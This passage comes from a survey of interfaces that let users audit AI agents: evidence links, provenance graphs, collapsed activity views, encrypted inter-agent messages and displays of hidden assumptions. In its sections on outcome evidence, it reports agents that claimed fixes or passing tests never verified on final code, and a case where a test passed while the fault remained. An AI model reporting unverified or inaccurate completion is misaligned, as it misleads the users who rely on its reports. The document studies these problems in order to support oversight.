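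On questions about images, this model answered 78.2% correctly, compared with 70.9% for the same base model trained to use tools without links. It also made fewer tool calls (3,486 versus 4,949). It scored 93.6% for traceability, but its training had directly rewarded traceability. The tasks involved looking things up and calculating, so the results are weak evidence about reports of deleted files or sent emails.

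The training examples came from older runs. A model that was given the correct answer wrote the explanations and links. To remove citations that made no difference, Yu and colleagues hid each piece of cited evidence and discarded the example if the answer and links stayed the same. This test is useful, but it also rejects good evidence when the same fact appears elsewhere in the run.

### Restoring the page behind an answer

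For a web agent, the evidence is often a page in a particular state. If the agent filtered apartments for students and sorted them by price, an ordinary link may open the page without the filter or the sort order. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a system that restores these settings.

They first studied 96 recorded runs by hand, marking the steps someone would need to trace or verify the answer. The runs averaged 12.3 steps, of which only 3.1 were marked. The others were mostly page loading, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

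HANSEL automates this selection. It converts the log into a list of steps, each with the agent's observation, reasoning, action and web address, and groups consecutive steps at the same address into a page. A language model receives the user's request, the agent's answer and the pages, and selects the pages that led to the answer. For each selected page, it writes a title and a short description, and copies the exact text to highlight, such as a search query, a selected filter or a price.

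The interface then opens the live page in an embedded browser, repeats the agent's clicks, scrolling and filter choices, and highlights the selected text in red. In one example, the user wanted the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent had searched in Highland Park. The filter and sorting were correct, so the user could fix the answer by changing the location on the restored page.

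A live page can be corrected in this way, but a saved copy would be better evidence of what the agent saw, because the live page may have changed since then. Repeating the agent's clicks is safe only for actions like searching and filtering, since a second click on "Place order" could buy the item twice.

HANSEL selected 227 of the 497 pages in the 96 runs. The researchers had marked about 80% of the pages it selected, and it found 86% of all the pages they marked. Of the highlighted snippets, 84% were valid. Some of the invalid ones came from reasoning that the model had wrongly treated as page content.

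In the user study, 14 people each checked eight answers, four with HANSEL and four with a baseline that showed the answer and links to the visited pages. Both versions included the full list of steps. Half the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had five minutes per task to submit the correct answer.

| | HANSEL | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the agent was right | 27 of 28 | 25 of 28 |
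| Correct when the agent was wrong | 19 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| Average time for a correct answer | 130 s | 168 s |
| Effort for a correct answer (out of 7) | 2.9 | 4.4 |

The savings in time and effort were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. The setting probably encouraged more checking than usual, because a researcher was present and had told participants to submit correct answers. Each task also had one right answer, unlike a request such as "tidy up the shared folder".

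### Graphs of what depended on what

A list of pages is enough when each page relates directly to the answer. In longer work, a report may cite a chart that a script made from a data file, and a reader may want to follow the whole chain back to the data. A provenance graph stores this chain as connections between actions, files and claims.

*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds such a graph from an ordinary log. The program adds a firm connection when a later call names something an earlier call returned, such as a file or web address. Weaker matches, such as shared values, remain candidates until a language model reviews them. If the address in call 40 of the folder run also appeared in the meeting notes read at call 27, a shared-value match could connect the two calls. The match would suggest where the agent got the address, but not that the user had approved it.

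*Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its graph during the run. The working agent reports each completed subtask to a second agent, which adds it to the graph and determines what that subtask depended on. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) instead captures the session from outside, so the record doesn't depend on what the working agent reports.

| System | Input | Connections | Evaluation |
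|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrails, by Wu and colleagues | Raw log after the run | A call produced, used or was informed by an item | Two example uses; early tests on 10 runs with 234 hand-marked connections |
| Graph of Trace, by Gao and colleagues | The agent's reports of finished subtasks | One subtask depended on another | Five experts, seven research projects |
| LEDGER, by Kim and colleagues | Captured events and transcript | Six types, including "produces", "checked by" and "supports" | Two worked cases |

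Only Graph of Trace has published accuracy figures. Experts judged 101 of 103 subtasks and 120 of 125 connections correct. They rated the graph's usability at 4.3 out of 5, against 2.5 for reading the dialogue, logs and code, but the study didn't test whether the graph helped them find more errors. Some mistakes made independent experiments look like a sequence, because the graph attached a new branch of work to the end of the previous one.

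In LEDGER, a program extracts the basic records by fixed rules, but a model groups them and chooses the connections, so Kim and colleagues keep the original records available to the reader. In one of their cases, an agent added a route-finding function to a software library and tested it, then added and tested protection against missing locations. The final report mentioned only one passing run, while LEDGER's graph showed which test covered which behavior.

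### Evidence that an outcome is true

A claim about an action needs a link to the call that carried it out, and a claim about an outcome needs one to the call that checked the result. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tried to repair a database with missing tables. It edited the code and reported that this "ensures tables exist". A link to the edit would have looked convincing, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code was discarding every database instruction because each began with a comment. Only a check of the running database could have supported the agent's claim.

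"The tests pass" must likewise point to a test run on the final version of the code, not to the edit before that run. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built other agents and reported on them. In four of the six unsupported reports on newly created agents, the coding agents vouched for code that had never run in its final form. By contrast, the records contradicted none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion.

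Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, guards against outdated results by tying each one to a digest, a short string that is computed from the source code and changes whenever the code does. A display could use the same method to cancel a statement's link as soon as the agent edits the code again.

Even a current result may not support the claim. In one of Gao's cases, the agent's edit broke the program that launches the tests, so neither requested test ran, yet the agent reported a fix. In another, the agent was asked to repair a "flush" command, which immediately sends on any waiting output. It left the command broken and made every ordinary write flush instead. The official test still passed because it wrote some text, called the command, wrote again and checked only that a flush had happened at some point. A link to that result would be accurate and current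 but still misleading, because the test itself was flawed.

Displays could at least name the kind of check the agent ran. *FeatureArc* (2026) classifies an agent's strongest check as relevant tests, unrelated tests, a manual check, a build only, or no check. For example, "The feature works (build only)" is more informative than a green tick.

The timing of the check matters too. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counts a report as grounded only if it names the relevant condition and cites evidence the agent saw during that run. If someone else's test passes later, the claim may be true, but the agent hadn't verified it when it made the claim.

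### When the links themselves mislead

A program can easily catch a citation to a file the agent never opened, because the log has no record of the agent opening it. Citations to files the agent opened but didn't use are much harder to catch. The absence of any links can also be informative. When an agent answered a question about wheelchair-accessible bars from what it called "domain knowledge", HANSEL had no page to show, so a user would know that the answer needed checking.

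Letting the model that wrote a claim choose its evidence is also risky. In the folder run, the agent had concluded that the survey files matched, so it would link "duplicates" to calls 24 and 25 and mark the claim as supported. A separate model might not reach the same conclusion, but the one in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study still found support far too often. For this claim, a fixed rule would be safer, such as requiring a full comparison of two files before a display marks them as duplicates.

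HANSEL's instructions require the linked evidence to show how the agent reached its answer, but not to establish that the answer is correct. Yet participants rated their confidence at 6.1 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.8 with the baseline, a much clearer difference than the one in accuracy. Some checked that the agent had taken the expected actions, but not whether it had carried them out correctly. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that an interface built for spotting errors raised confidence more than accuracy.

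Links from a summary's statements to the recorded actions can't reveal what the summary omits. A display could also link each action that changed something to the statement that mentions it, and mark any such action that no statement mentions.

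## Collapsed and expandable activity views

Links from a summary to the log help only if users open them, and no screen has room for everything they lead to. Most agent interfaces therefore use progressive disclosure, which shows a short view first and more detail on request. The idea comes from software with too many menus, and it suits a record of an agent's actions less well.

### From menus to algorithms

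In 1984, Carroll and Carrithers at IBM gave new users a word processor that blocked its advanced functions. These users got started faster and lost less time to errors than people who learned on the full version. The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen later described the general pattern of putting common options on the first screen and rare ones on a second, as many print dialogs do. The designer has to pick the right options for the first screen and make it obvious how to reach the second. Nielsen also warned that people often get lost when a design has more than two levels.

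Choosing what to show first is harder for an agent's activity view than for print settings. A company can count how often people use each print setting, and the settings stay the same, whereas every agent run is different. Usage figures might show that people almost never open the entry for a file read, but in the folder run, the partial reads at calls 24 and 25 are the only sign of the mistake.

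In their 2020 paper *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker studied when people want more information about an algorithm. Their program estimated people's moods from their writing. One version gave only an overall estimate, while a more transparent version also colored each word according to the mood it suggested. People expected the transparent version to be more accurate, but changed their minds after using it. The colors helped them understand how the program worked, but also exposed its errors on individual words. People were more likely to consult the extra information, and learned more from it, while they were still forming an idea of how the program worked.

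Springer and Whittaker recommend starting with simplified feedback, even if it hides some errors. That is reasonable for a mood estimate, where a few misjudged words may hardly affect the total, but it is bad advice for the folder run, where the single hidden error is the one that matters. Their finding about timing applies better to agents. Someone new to an agent will probably want to open more of its work than someone who has used it for months, so one fixed default is unlikely to suit both.

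### What the closed line says

Suppose a display collapses calls 18 to 30 of the folder run, which include the wrong deletion, into one line. The line could take several forms:

| Collapsed line | What the user learns without opening it |
|---|---|
| 13 actions | The agent did something |
| 9 reads, 2 deletions, 2 renames | Two files are gone |
| Deleted `budget (1).xlsx` and `survey (1).csv`; 11 other actions | Which files are gone |
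| Deleted `budget (1).xlsx` (read in full) and `survey (1).csv` (read lines 1–20); 11 other actions | How much of each file the agent read first |

Only the last line gives the user a reason to open it. A program could write all four lines by fixed rules, without a language model, because the log already contains the file names and line ranges.

The designer also has to decide how the user expands a collapsed line and where the detail appears. Qwen's *Compact Mode Design* compares Claude Code with Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent for the terminal. Pressing Ctrl+O in Claude Code replaces the conversation on screen with a separate transcript, while in Qwen Code it changes how each item appears within the conversation.

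Expanding an item in place helps readers keep their position, because the lines around it stay where they were. A separate transcript has more room and can have its own search. According to amanparmar3's *Claude Code for Everything*, Claude Code's optional fullscreen display offers both, letting users click a tool's output to expand it or press Ctrl+O for a searchable transcript.

Some text shouldn't stay collapsed. Since October 30, 2026, Claude Code has prevented users from approving a recently blocked call that they can't read in full, even if the only obstacle is a short terminal window, according to Anthropic's change log (2026).

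### Four layers in Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI, a research prototype that Microsoft released in 2025, has a more complete set of layers. It carries out tasks mainly through a web browser. The user can edit the plan before the agent starts. The agent's work then appears under the steps of that plan. Finished steps collapse to a summary, and the user can expand them to see the individual actions, which link to screenshots of the browser at the time.

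For a pizza order like the one described earlier, one path through the layers might look like this:

```
Plan step      Add the chosen items to the cart
Step summary   Added three items to the cart
Action         Clicked "Add to cart" for the garlic bread
Screenshot     Cart with two items
```

The lower layers provide better evidence as well as more detail. A model writes the plan and the summary, the software records the click, and the screenshot shows how the website responded. In this example, the summary is wrong, and the software accurately recorded a click that didn't work, so only the screenshot shows the error. A user who stops at the click record, the third layer, would come away more confident in a false summary.

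Organizing the record by plan step can also make it harder to find actions that serve no step in the plan. If the agent accepts a website's terms or signs up for a newsletter along the way, the user may not think to look for that under "Add the chosen items to the cart".

### How Claude Code hid its file names

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Claude Code listed each file the agent read and each pattern it searched for. Version 2.1.20, released in early 2026, replaced these details with lines such as "Read 3 files" and "Searched for 1 pattern".

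Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, explained the reasons for the new display on Hacker News. When Anthropic first released the tool, its model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 often ran for minutes, hours or days, and users complained of too much output. Terminals also have little space and only one font size. Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month, and Cherny wrote that most users preferred it, though he gave no figures.

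Many of the developers who replied to Cherny wanted the file names back so they could catch mistakes early. One had often noticed the agent reading the wrong files and interrupted it to add context, which saved thousands of tokens. Another, a chief technology officer, said that in a large company's code, files containing the word "payment" can belong to unrelated parts of the business. He wanted to see which ones the agent opened in the first three seconds to check that it was heading in the right direction. He would then turn to other work, and had no use for the rest of the output.

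Others asked what anyone could do with the line "Read 2 files", and one suggested that a spinner would be just as informative. Cherny answered that users still needed some understanding of what the model was doing. That is a reason to show something, but it doesn't explain how a bare count helps. Users might notice from a count that the agent is reading 50 files for a one-line fix, but they can't tell from it whether the agent is reading the right files.

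The strongest objection came from a screen-reader user who runs technology at an accessibility company. Sighted users can skim a long display, but a screen reader speaks every line in order. The new default gave this user too little detail, while the fuller verbose mode made the screen reader speak whole files and the agent's reasoning. Boris Cherny replied that Anthropic had changed verbose mode to solve this problem.

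The result was three levels:

| View | Files and searches | Reasoning, subagent output and hook output |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Counts | Hidden |
| Verbose mode | Names | Hidden |
| Ctrl+O | Names | Shown |

Subagents are further agents to which the main agent hands part of a task, and hooks are scripts that run automatically at set points.

The new verbose mode was close to what many developers had asked for, but they kept rejecting it because they remembered the old one. Cherny later agreed that Anthropic should probably have renamed it. One user also found that the deepest level, opened with Ctrl+O, showed full detail for only the last four messages, and that seeing the rest required Ctrl+E. Cherny attributed the limit to slow terminals and promised to raise it. Nielsen described both problems, an unclear route to the detail and too many levels.

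In version 2.1.45, Anthropic began showing the current file or search pattern beneath the summary line while the agent is working, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.45*. This helps someone watching, but this detail disappears once the line collapses, so anyone reviewing the session later still sees only a count.

An unofficial patch, *show file in collapsed read*, keeps the file names on the collapsed line. It shows up to three names. For longer lists, it shows only the last one and the number of others. The patch needed no new data because Claude Code had already extracted the names and was discarding them. The original request to Anthropic had 184 reactions when the patch's developer wrote about it.

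File names alone wouldn't have exposed the mistake in the folder run. The patch would show the reads at calls 24 and 25 as "Read 2 files" followed by both survey file names, but not the line ranges. One developer in the Hacker News thread had asked to see which part of each file the agent read.

Anthropic has since made the verbose setting carry over between sessions. On July 20, 2026, it announced a screen-reader mode that replaces the visual layout with plain text in reading order, as Agentpedia's *Claude Code Screen Reader Mode* explains. This makes the output easier to listen to, but listeners can't skim, so they still need a well-chosen short version.

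### Status lines for background agents

Subagents make the main view even less informative, since several may be working out of sight at once. Claude Code can show a short progress summary for each, such as "Comparing survey files". In Anthropic's developer kit, the model writes these summaries at regular intervals from a copy of the subagent's conversation.

Almost all the cost is in reading the conversation. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens of new input for Claude Fable 5.2 and $0.20 per million for text in the prompt cache, a temporary store of text the model has recently processed. Suppose a subagent's conversation stays at about 100,000 tokens and its status line changes every 30 seconds for an hour:

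| | Each update | 120 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation in the cache | $0.02 | $2.40 |
| Conversation not in the cache | $0.80 | $96.00 |

Writing the line adds less than a tenth of a cent each time, but a status line is cheap only if the cache is available. That probably explains a change Anthropic made on November 4, 2026. On some cloud services, or with usage reporting turned off, a summary can now wait up to five minutes for the subagent's next response if the cache is empty. The line may therefore be out of date. For example, a user could read "Comparing survey files" several minutes after the subagent had deleted one.

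A simpler option is to display the latest log entry, such as "Deleting `survey (1).csv`". This needs no model and can't introduce an error about the action, but the line may change too fast to read and doesn't show the action's purpose.

Either kind of line disappears when the next one replaces it, so a user who missed it needs another way to see the subagent's work. On November 6, Anthropic added finished subagents from earlier in the session to Claude Code's task list, and users can reopen them even after a restart.

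### What other agents show by default

Several other coding agents also start with a condensed view. According to OpenAI's documentation, the main agent in Codex waits for all its subagents and then gives one combined response, but users can switch to a subagent's thread with the `/agent` command. The AI Agent Index, a catalog from MIT, describes Codex's trace as visible but summarized, with an optional transcript mode.

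| Agent | Short view | Route to more detail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Counts of files and searches, plus the current one while active | Verbose mode, then Ctrl+O |
| Codex | Summarized trace and a combined response from subagents | Transcript mode, or `/agent` for one subagent |
| Qwen Code (compact mode) | Shortened tool output | Ctrl+O |

A user of version 2.3 of Cursor, an AI code editor, saw "Reading" with a file name while the agent worked, then only "Read" when it finished. The person who replied in the forum thread *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat* treated this as a possible fault and suggested turning off some add-on tools. Claude Code's designers had deliberately chosen nearly the same behavior.

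By contrast, the agent in Google's coding environment, Antigravity, produces task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings for users to review instead of raw tool calls. *From IDE to Black Box*, a post on Google's developer forum, complains that a later update hid too much of the work. It asks for clearer displays of code changes, visible terminal activity and an optional live view. The post claims to speak for many developers without giving evidence, but its requests are similar to those in the Claude Code thread.

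### Codex's unreadable messages between agents

Users could still find the information at issue in the Claude Code dispute. Codex users faced a stricter limit in June 2026, when OpenAI began encrypting the instructions that a main agent sends to its subagents. The session log still recorded that the main agent had delegated something, but showed unreadable characters in place of the instructions.

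*The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) traces the encryption of instructions between AI agents through Codex's releases. The encryption first appeared on June 8 and became unavoidable for two of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, on July 14. Only OpenAI's servers hold the key. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna still used readable messages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*.

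The missing text matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose the main agent in the folder run had asked a subagent to remove duplicates, and the subagent compared only the first 20 lines of each file. The subagent may have ignored an instruction to "Compare the files in full", or the main agent may have told it "The first 20 lines are enough". The subagent's calls would look the same either way, so a user who can't read the message can't tell which agent to fix.

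*Regression* (ignatremizov, 2026), a complaint filed on GitHub on June 13 by Ignat Remizov, the chief technology officer of a payments company, objects to the loss of a readable record of the agents' tasks. Remizov proposed that Codex also save a readable copy of the messages on the user's computer, without asking OpenAI to stop encrypting them, and he built a version that does this. The reference for OpenAI's programming interface describes content exchanged between agents as "plaintext or encrypted", so the interface allows for both forms.

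An OpenAI contributor declined the request because the system was still under development, and the complaint remained open on July 25, according to Vaughan. OpenAI hadn't explained the encryption. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may want to stop competitors from training models on the messages, or to avoid storing readable text on its servers. Remizov's proposal would be easy to accept if the reason is privacy, because the readable copy would stay with the user, but it would defeat the purpose of the encryption if the reason is competition.

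Vaughan suggests setting Codex to ask before it starts a subagent, because the approval prompt shows the instructions before they are encrypted. Users could then save the instructions, but they would have to approve every delegation. Vaughan also argues that the encryption conflicts with the European Union's record-keeping rules for high-risk AI systems. Those rules won't apply until December 2027, and whether they cover a coding agent depends on its use.

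### Hidden, costly and missing detail

When users complain that any of these products hides information, the remedy depends on whether the software kept it. If it did, a better display can show it. Claude Code stores its session logs on the user's computer. Without any changes from Anthropic, one developer used them to build a viewer that shows file reads, searches, edits and subagent activity. Tessl, a software company, reports that the developer wanted a middle ground between the default display and verbose mode.

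Detail can be available but hard to reach, and the difficulty depends on the user. One extra keypress is a small nuisance for a sighted developer, while the screen-reader user had to listen to pages of text to find one file name. Rewinding a conversation in Claude Code can make detail harder for everyone to reach. If the user then switches to another display mode, the reopened session starts from the rewound point. A longer transcript remains on disk, according to Anthropic's documentation, but the user has to know that the file exists and where to look.

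No display can recover detail that the software never produced or didn't keep. Claude Code stopped showing the model's reasoning by default in 2026, and in another Hacker News comment bcherny explained that this saves time because the software no longer needs summaries of the reasoning. Users can turn the summaries back on, but they have to do so before the run they want to understand. Codex's encrypted messages still exist, but only OpenAI can make them readable, so they don't help a developer investigating an error.

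Decisions about what to log therefore matter more than decisions about what to display. Anthropic could restore file names in a later version of Claude Code because the tool had already been recording them. If the log of the folder run had recorded file names without line ranges, no later display could show that some files were only partly read. A log alone would not be enough to recover the sixty missing responses, because the harness would have had to save a copy of the file before deleting it.

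## Showing the agent's choices and assumptions

Even a log with every file name and line range shows only what the agent did, not what else it could reasonably have done with the same request. For instance, the entry for call 40 of the folder run includes the address that received the report, but doesn't show that the agent had to choose it.

### The aquarium tickets

In an invented example from *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), a teacher asks an agent what aquarium tickets would cost for 50 children aged 7 to 9 and six adults. The teacher checks the agent's steps against the aquarium's website, confirms that the price is within budget and tells the agent to buy the tickets. On arrival, the school has to pay a surcharge because the agent had wrongly assumed that all the children were state residents. The agent's record was accurate. The researchers call this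 result "task-valid", because the price was correct for the request as written, but not "user-valid", because it didn't fit the teacher's circumstances.

In a study of a web agent, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State. Only two people noticed, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, which the agent failed to provide. Three people noticed that ticket prices also varied by day, and they differed on whether to use the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices.

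Each website's layout seems to have determined whether the agent assumed that the user was a resident. On the aquarium's site, the agent consistently left the tick box for residents blank. On the Seattle Children's Museum's site, which lists all its prices on one page, the same agent consistently assumed that the user was a resident. Leaving a box blank isn't an action, so it isn't logged, and a display built only from logged actions can't show it.

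Agents rarely stop when a constraint is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) compared agents' performance on fully specified tasks and on versions with missing or ambiguous information. When the goal was unclear, completion fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents paused to ask for information. When a constraint was unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance fell by 73.0. The agents usually finished these tasks, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would have seen little wrong.

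*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) classifies an agent's response to an incomplete request by whether the agent asks a question, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of noticing the gap. The last is the hardest for users to notice, and researchers have tried several ways to expose it.

### Showing several paths after the run

A path map shows the results of other reasonable choices alongside the agent's own. For the teacher, it might give one total if all the children are residents and a higher one if none are. These alternatives resemble the foils in automated planning, but the user doesn't have to think of them.

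Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues tested the idea on data analysis, where the choice of statistical model or control variables can change the answer. They recruited 48 people who knew some statistics but weren't experts. The two questions were whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and how size affects capuchin monkeys' chances of winning a fight. For each question, the researchers had an AI agent carry out nine defensible analyses from a set designed by experts. The results ranged from negative to positive.

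Every participant saw a single result for one question and several results for the other. The single result was always the lowest or the highest of the nine. For the other question, half the participants saw three results (lowest, median and highest) and half saw all nine. The display sorted the results by size, with a grid underneath marking the choices that produced each one.

Before and after seeing the results, participants gave their best estimate and a range of plausible values. The main measure was the weight of advice, the share of the distance from their first estimate to the displayed result that they moved:

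weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 10, sees a result of 30 and ends at 25 has a weight of 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means they ignored the result and 1 means they adopted it. The researchers treated a high weight on an extreme result as overreliance. These are the preregistered comparisons, with effect sizes in standard deviations:

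| Effect of seeing several paths | Effect size (interval) | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Weight placed on an extreme result | −0.63 (−0.99 to −0.24) | −0.28 |
| Distance of final estimate from the median result | −0.38 (−0.76 to 0.00) | −0.95 standardized units |
| Width of plausible range | 0.09 (−0.23 to 0.39) | 2% of the scale |
| Time spent reviewing | 0.96 (0.68 to 1.25) | 138 seconds longer |
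| Mental load from the task's complexity | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.70) | 0.67 on a 9-point scale |
| Mental load from the presentation | 0.31 (−0.06 to 0.67) | 0.41 on a 9-point scale |
| Productive mental effort | 0.17 (−0.17 to 0.50) | 0.18 on a 9-point scale |

The paper calls the effect on reliance "very large", but it uses cut-offs intended for correlations. By the usual standard for differences between conditions, −0.63 is a medium effect. It is also measured against the worst case, because people who saw one path always saw an extreme result, while people who saw several always saw the median too. Someone shown only the median result might have done just as well as someone shown all nine. The researchers chose extremes to test whether people anchor on a single result at all. They also departed from their preregistered plan by excluding weights below −0.5 or above 1.5 as outliers.

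People who saw analyses that contradicted one another moved less toward an extreme, but their plausible range changed surprisingly little, meaning they were hardly less certain of their answers. Some told the researchers that they had looked for the one correct analysis, and one had picked the analysis closest to their existing beliefs, which is easier to do when alternatives are shown.

Participants rarely thought of alternatives themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative model or control variable. A display that invites users to question the agent's choices without showing the alternatives would probably get little response.

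How many paths to show is still unclear. Compared with three paths, nine reduced the weight on extreme results a little further (−0.20, interval −0.74 to 0.34) and brought estimates closer to the median (−0.24, −0.80 to 0.34). Nine paths also increased the load from the task's complexity (0.22, −0.36 to 0.78) and slightly reduced productive effort (−0.14, −0.75 to 0.43). The researchers conclude that extra paths bring diminishing returns and that a sample may be a good compromise. That's plausible, but this comparison wasn't preregistered and each group had only 24 people. Every interval also includes zero, so nine paths could be considerably better than three, or worse.

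### Pointing out choices during the run

A path map needs extra work from the agent, and the user sees it only at the end. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to point out choices while the agent was still working.

The researchers first interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten often watched their agents to catch errors, and one had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But watching often felt like a waste of time, and most interviewees found the traces hard to follow. They wanted help that stayed in the background and was easy to ignore.

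The result was Sidecar, a browser extension that adds a second chat beside the agent's. When the user sends the agent a prompt, Sidecar begins collecting the conversation, the agent's reasoning trace and any code the agent writes. For video tasks, it also samples frames from the output. A small, fast model reads this material and writes "decision cards", which name choices the user's prompt didn't specify. If the agent is building an app for organizing potluck dinners, a card might describe the formula the agent chose for calculating the number of dishes from the number of guests, and the user can open the card to see the code.

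Sidecar extracts decisions only after collecting a minimum amount of evidence, and each card cites the material it came from. It offers more cards as the wait lengthens and the agent produces more work, but adds none while the user is typing to the agent. Separate "explore" cards suggest directions the user might want to take, such as tracking guests' allergies.

Sixteen people, also from a large technology company, then worked on deliberately vague tasks for about 15 minutes with Sidecar and 15 minutes without it. Half made short videos and half built small web tools. They rated both conditions from 1 to 7, with these medians:

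| Rating | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered alternatives they wouldn't have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 | .021 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 | .005 |
| Noticed choices they hadn't asked for | 5.0 | 6.0 | .242 |
| Understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 | .268 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 | .003 |

Participants' ratings of how well they noticed unrequested choices, the measure closest to the purpose of the decision cards, didn't improve significantly. Even an improvement would have been weak evidence, because people who miss a choice don't know that they missed it. The interviews were more encouraging. Six participants described discovering unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One of them realized with Sidecar what kind of game the agent was building in time to step in, but had realized this without Sidecar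 only after seeing the finished interface.

With Sidecar, people also spent less of their waiting time in other browser tabs, 13% compared with 35% without it. Pu and colleagues recorded this automatically rather than relying on people's memory, but it doesn't measure what people understood. The study also compared having all of Sidecar's features with having none of them, so the decision cards may have contributed less than the side chat or the explore cards.

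The doubling of mental demand has more than one explanation. Participants welcomed the extra thinking about their task, but they also had to interpret the cards and relate them to the agent's work. One participant was still following up a suggestion when the next appeared, and described getting caught in a loop of thinking ahead. A designer with no coding background had specified neither the algorithm nor the font and spacing in her prompt. She was happy to leave the algorithm to the agent and had no use for a card about it. She would rather have known where the agent got the font and spacing.

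### Keeping a record of abandoned directions

Cards that appear during a run don't help someone who has left an agent working overnight. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a display for researchers who come back to a finished run. One researcher they interviewed had discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000.

Atlas organizes a run at three levels. The goal level is the research question, the decision level covers what the agent chose and what it set aside, and the artifact level holds what it collected or produced, such as papers, hypotheses and experiments. A tree connects them, with the goal at the root and one node for each of the agent's turns. Its branches show directions that the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out. Part of the tree for one of the paper's examples, simplified, might look like this:

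```
Goal: find out when and why AI answers based on retrieved documents fail
├── Pursued: irrelevant passages
├── Pursued: position of the relevant passage
│   └── Hypothesis → experiment → finding
├── Pursued: size of the text chunks
└── Ruled out: questions that need several steps of reasoning
    Reason: too loosely defined, given the existing papers
```

A user who doubts a finding can trace it to the decision that led to it and read why the agent ruled out a direction. Some participants also wanted to reopen directions from the tree, which Suh and colleagues leave to future work.

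In the main study, 14 researchers reviewed two runs on questions from their own work, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary chat with a file viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average. Participants rated Atlas higher for making the agent's decisions clear (a median of 6.0 out of 7, against 3.8) and reported a lower workload (8.8 out of 20, against 12.0). The deferred and ruled-out directions also appeared in the ordinary chat, but participants had trouble finding them in the text. A better layout may therefore be enough for choices that the agent has already written down.

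Several participants used the directions the agent had abandoned to plan their next steps. One saw that the agent had tested only two of its four or five hypotheses and wanted to follow up on two of the others.

Atlas reduced workload while Sidecar raised mental demand, probably because the studies used different baselines. Without Atlas, participants had to search a long transcript, while participants in the other study could read their messages until the agent finished if they didn't have Sidecar.

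All the ratings in the Atlas study are self-reported, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings don't show whether people checked the agent's work more accurately. In a later week-long trial, however, one participant gathered from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then learned from the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

### How a display can invent or miss a choice

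| | Path maps | Sidecar | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| When users see the choices | After the run | During the run | After the run |
| What identifies the choices | Experts' list, in the study | A second model | The agent itself |
| Possible false entry | An alternative that doesn't fit the request | A choice misread from unfinished work | An alternative added to fill a quota |
| Likely omission | A choice missing from the list | A default that leaves no evidence | A choice the agent didn't recognize |
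| What the study measured | Changes in estimates, review time, self-reported load | Self-reports, time away from the page | Self-reports |

None of these studies measured how accurately people identify an agent's hidden assumptions. Even the path map study, which comes closest, had no correct answer to score against. A more direct test would be to plant known assumptions in a set of runs and count how many of them users find.

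Human experts vetted the alternatives in the path map study, but in everyday use an agent would have to generate its own. It might include paths that make no sense, or leave out residency because it hadn't identified it as relevant.

Sidecar's citations let users check a card, but a card can cite real evidence and still misinterpret it. Its explore cards sometimes went beyond the evidence. One suggested adjusting how fast the camera moved in a video the participant couldn't see yet, and the participant replied that the video wasn't jerky. Pu and colleagues don't report how many of the 54 decisions Sidecar displayed were real choices, or how many real choices it missed.

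In Atlas, the agent writes down alternatives as it works, so no one has to reconstruct them later. However, its instructions call for two or three deferred directions in two of the five phases of each research cycle, unless only one path is plausible. Runs averaged 15.9 turns, or about three cycles if each phase takes one turn, so this instruction alone would produce roughly 13 to 19 deferred directions per run; the actual average was 22.2. Many may have been serious options, but the number recorded is weak evidence of how many the agent would have considered without being asked.

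The agent also can't list a choice it didn't identify as one. It might never record a sample limit of 20 as a branch. In the folder run, the agent might record that it had considered a different subfolder for the survey files, but not that it had treated matching first lines as proof of a duplicate. A second model that compared the request with the log would be more likely to spot this assumption, because the log contains the line ranges.

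### Asking during the run or showing choices afterwards

Instead of displaying its choices and assumptions, an agent can ask the user about them. Half the participants in the web agent study wanted more clarifying questions, and two of them wanted the questions grouped into one interruption. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking about every choice, such as whether to trust a particular website, would burden users too much. They instead listed the agent's assumptions alongside its trace.

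*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a long line of research that weighs the improvement an answer would bring against the cost of asking. In its simplest form, a question is worth asking if

chance that the answer changes the action × cost of the wrong action > cost of the interruption.

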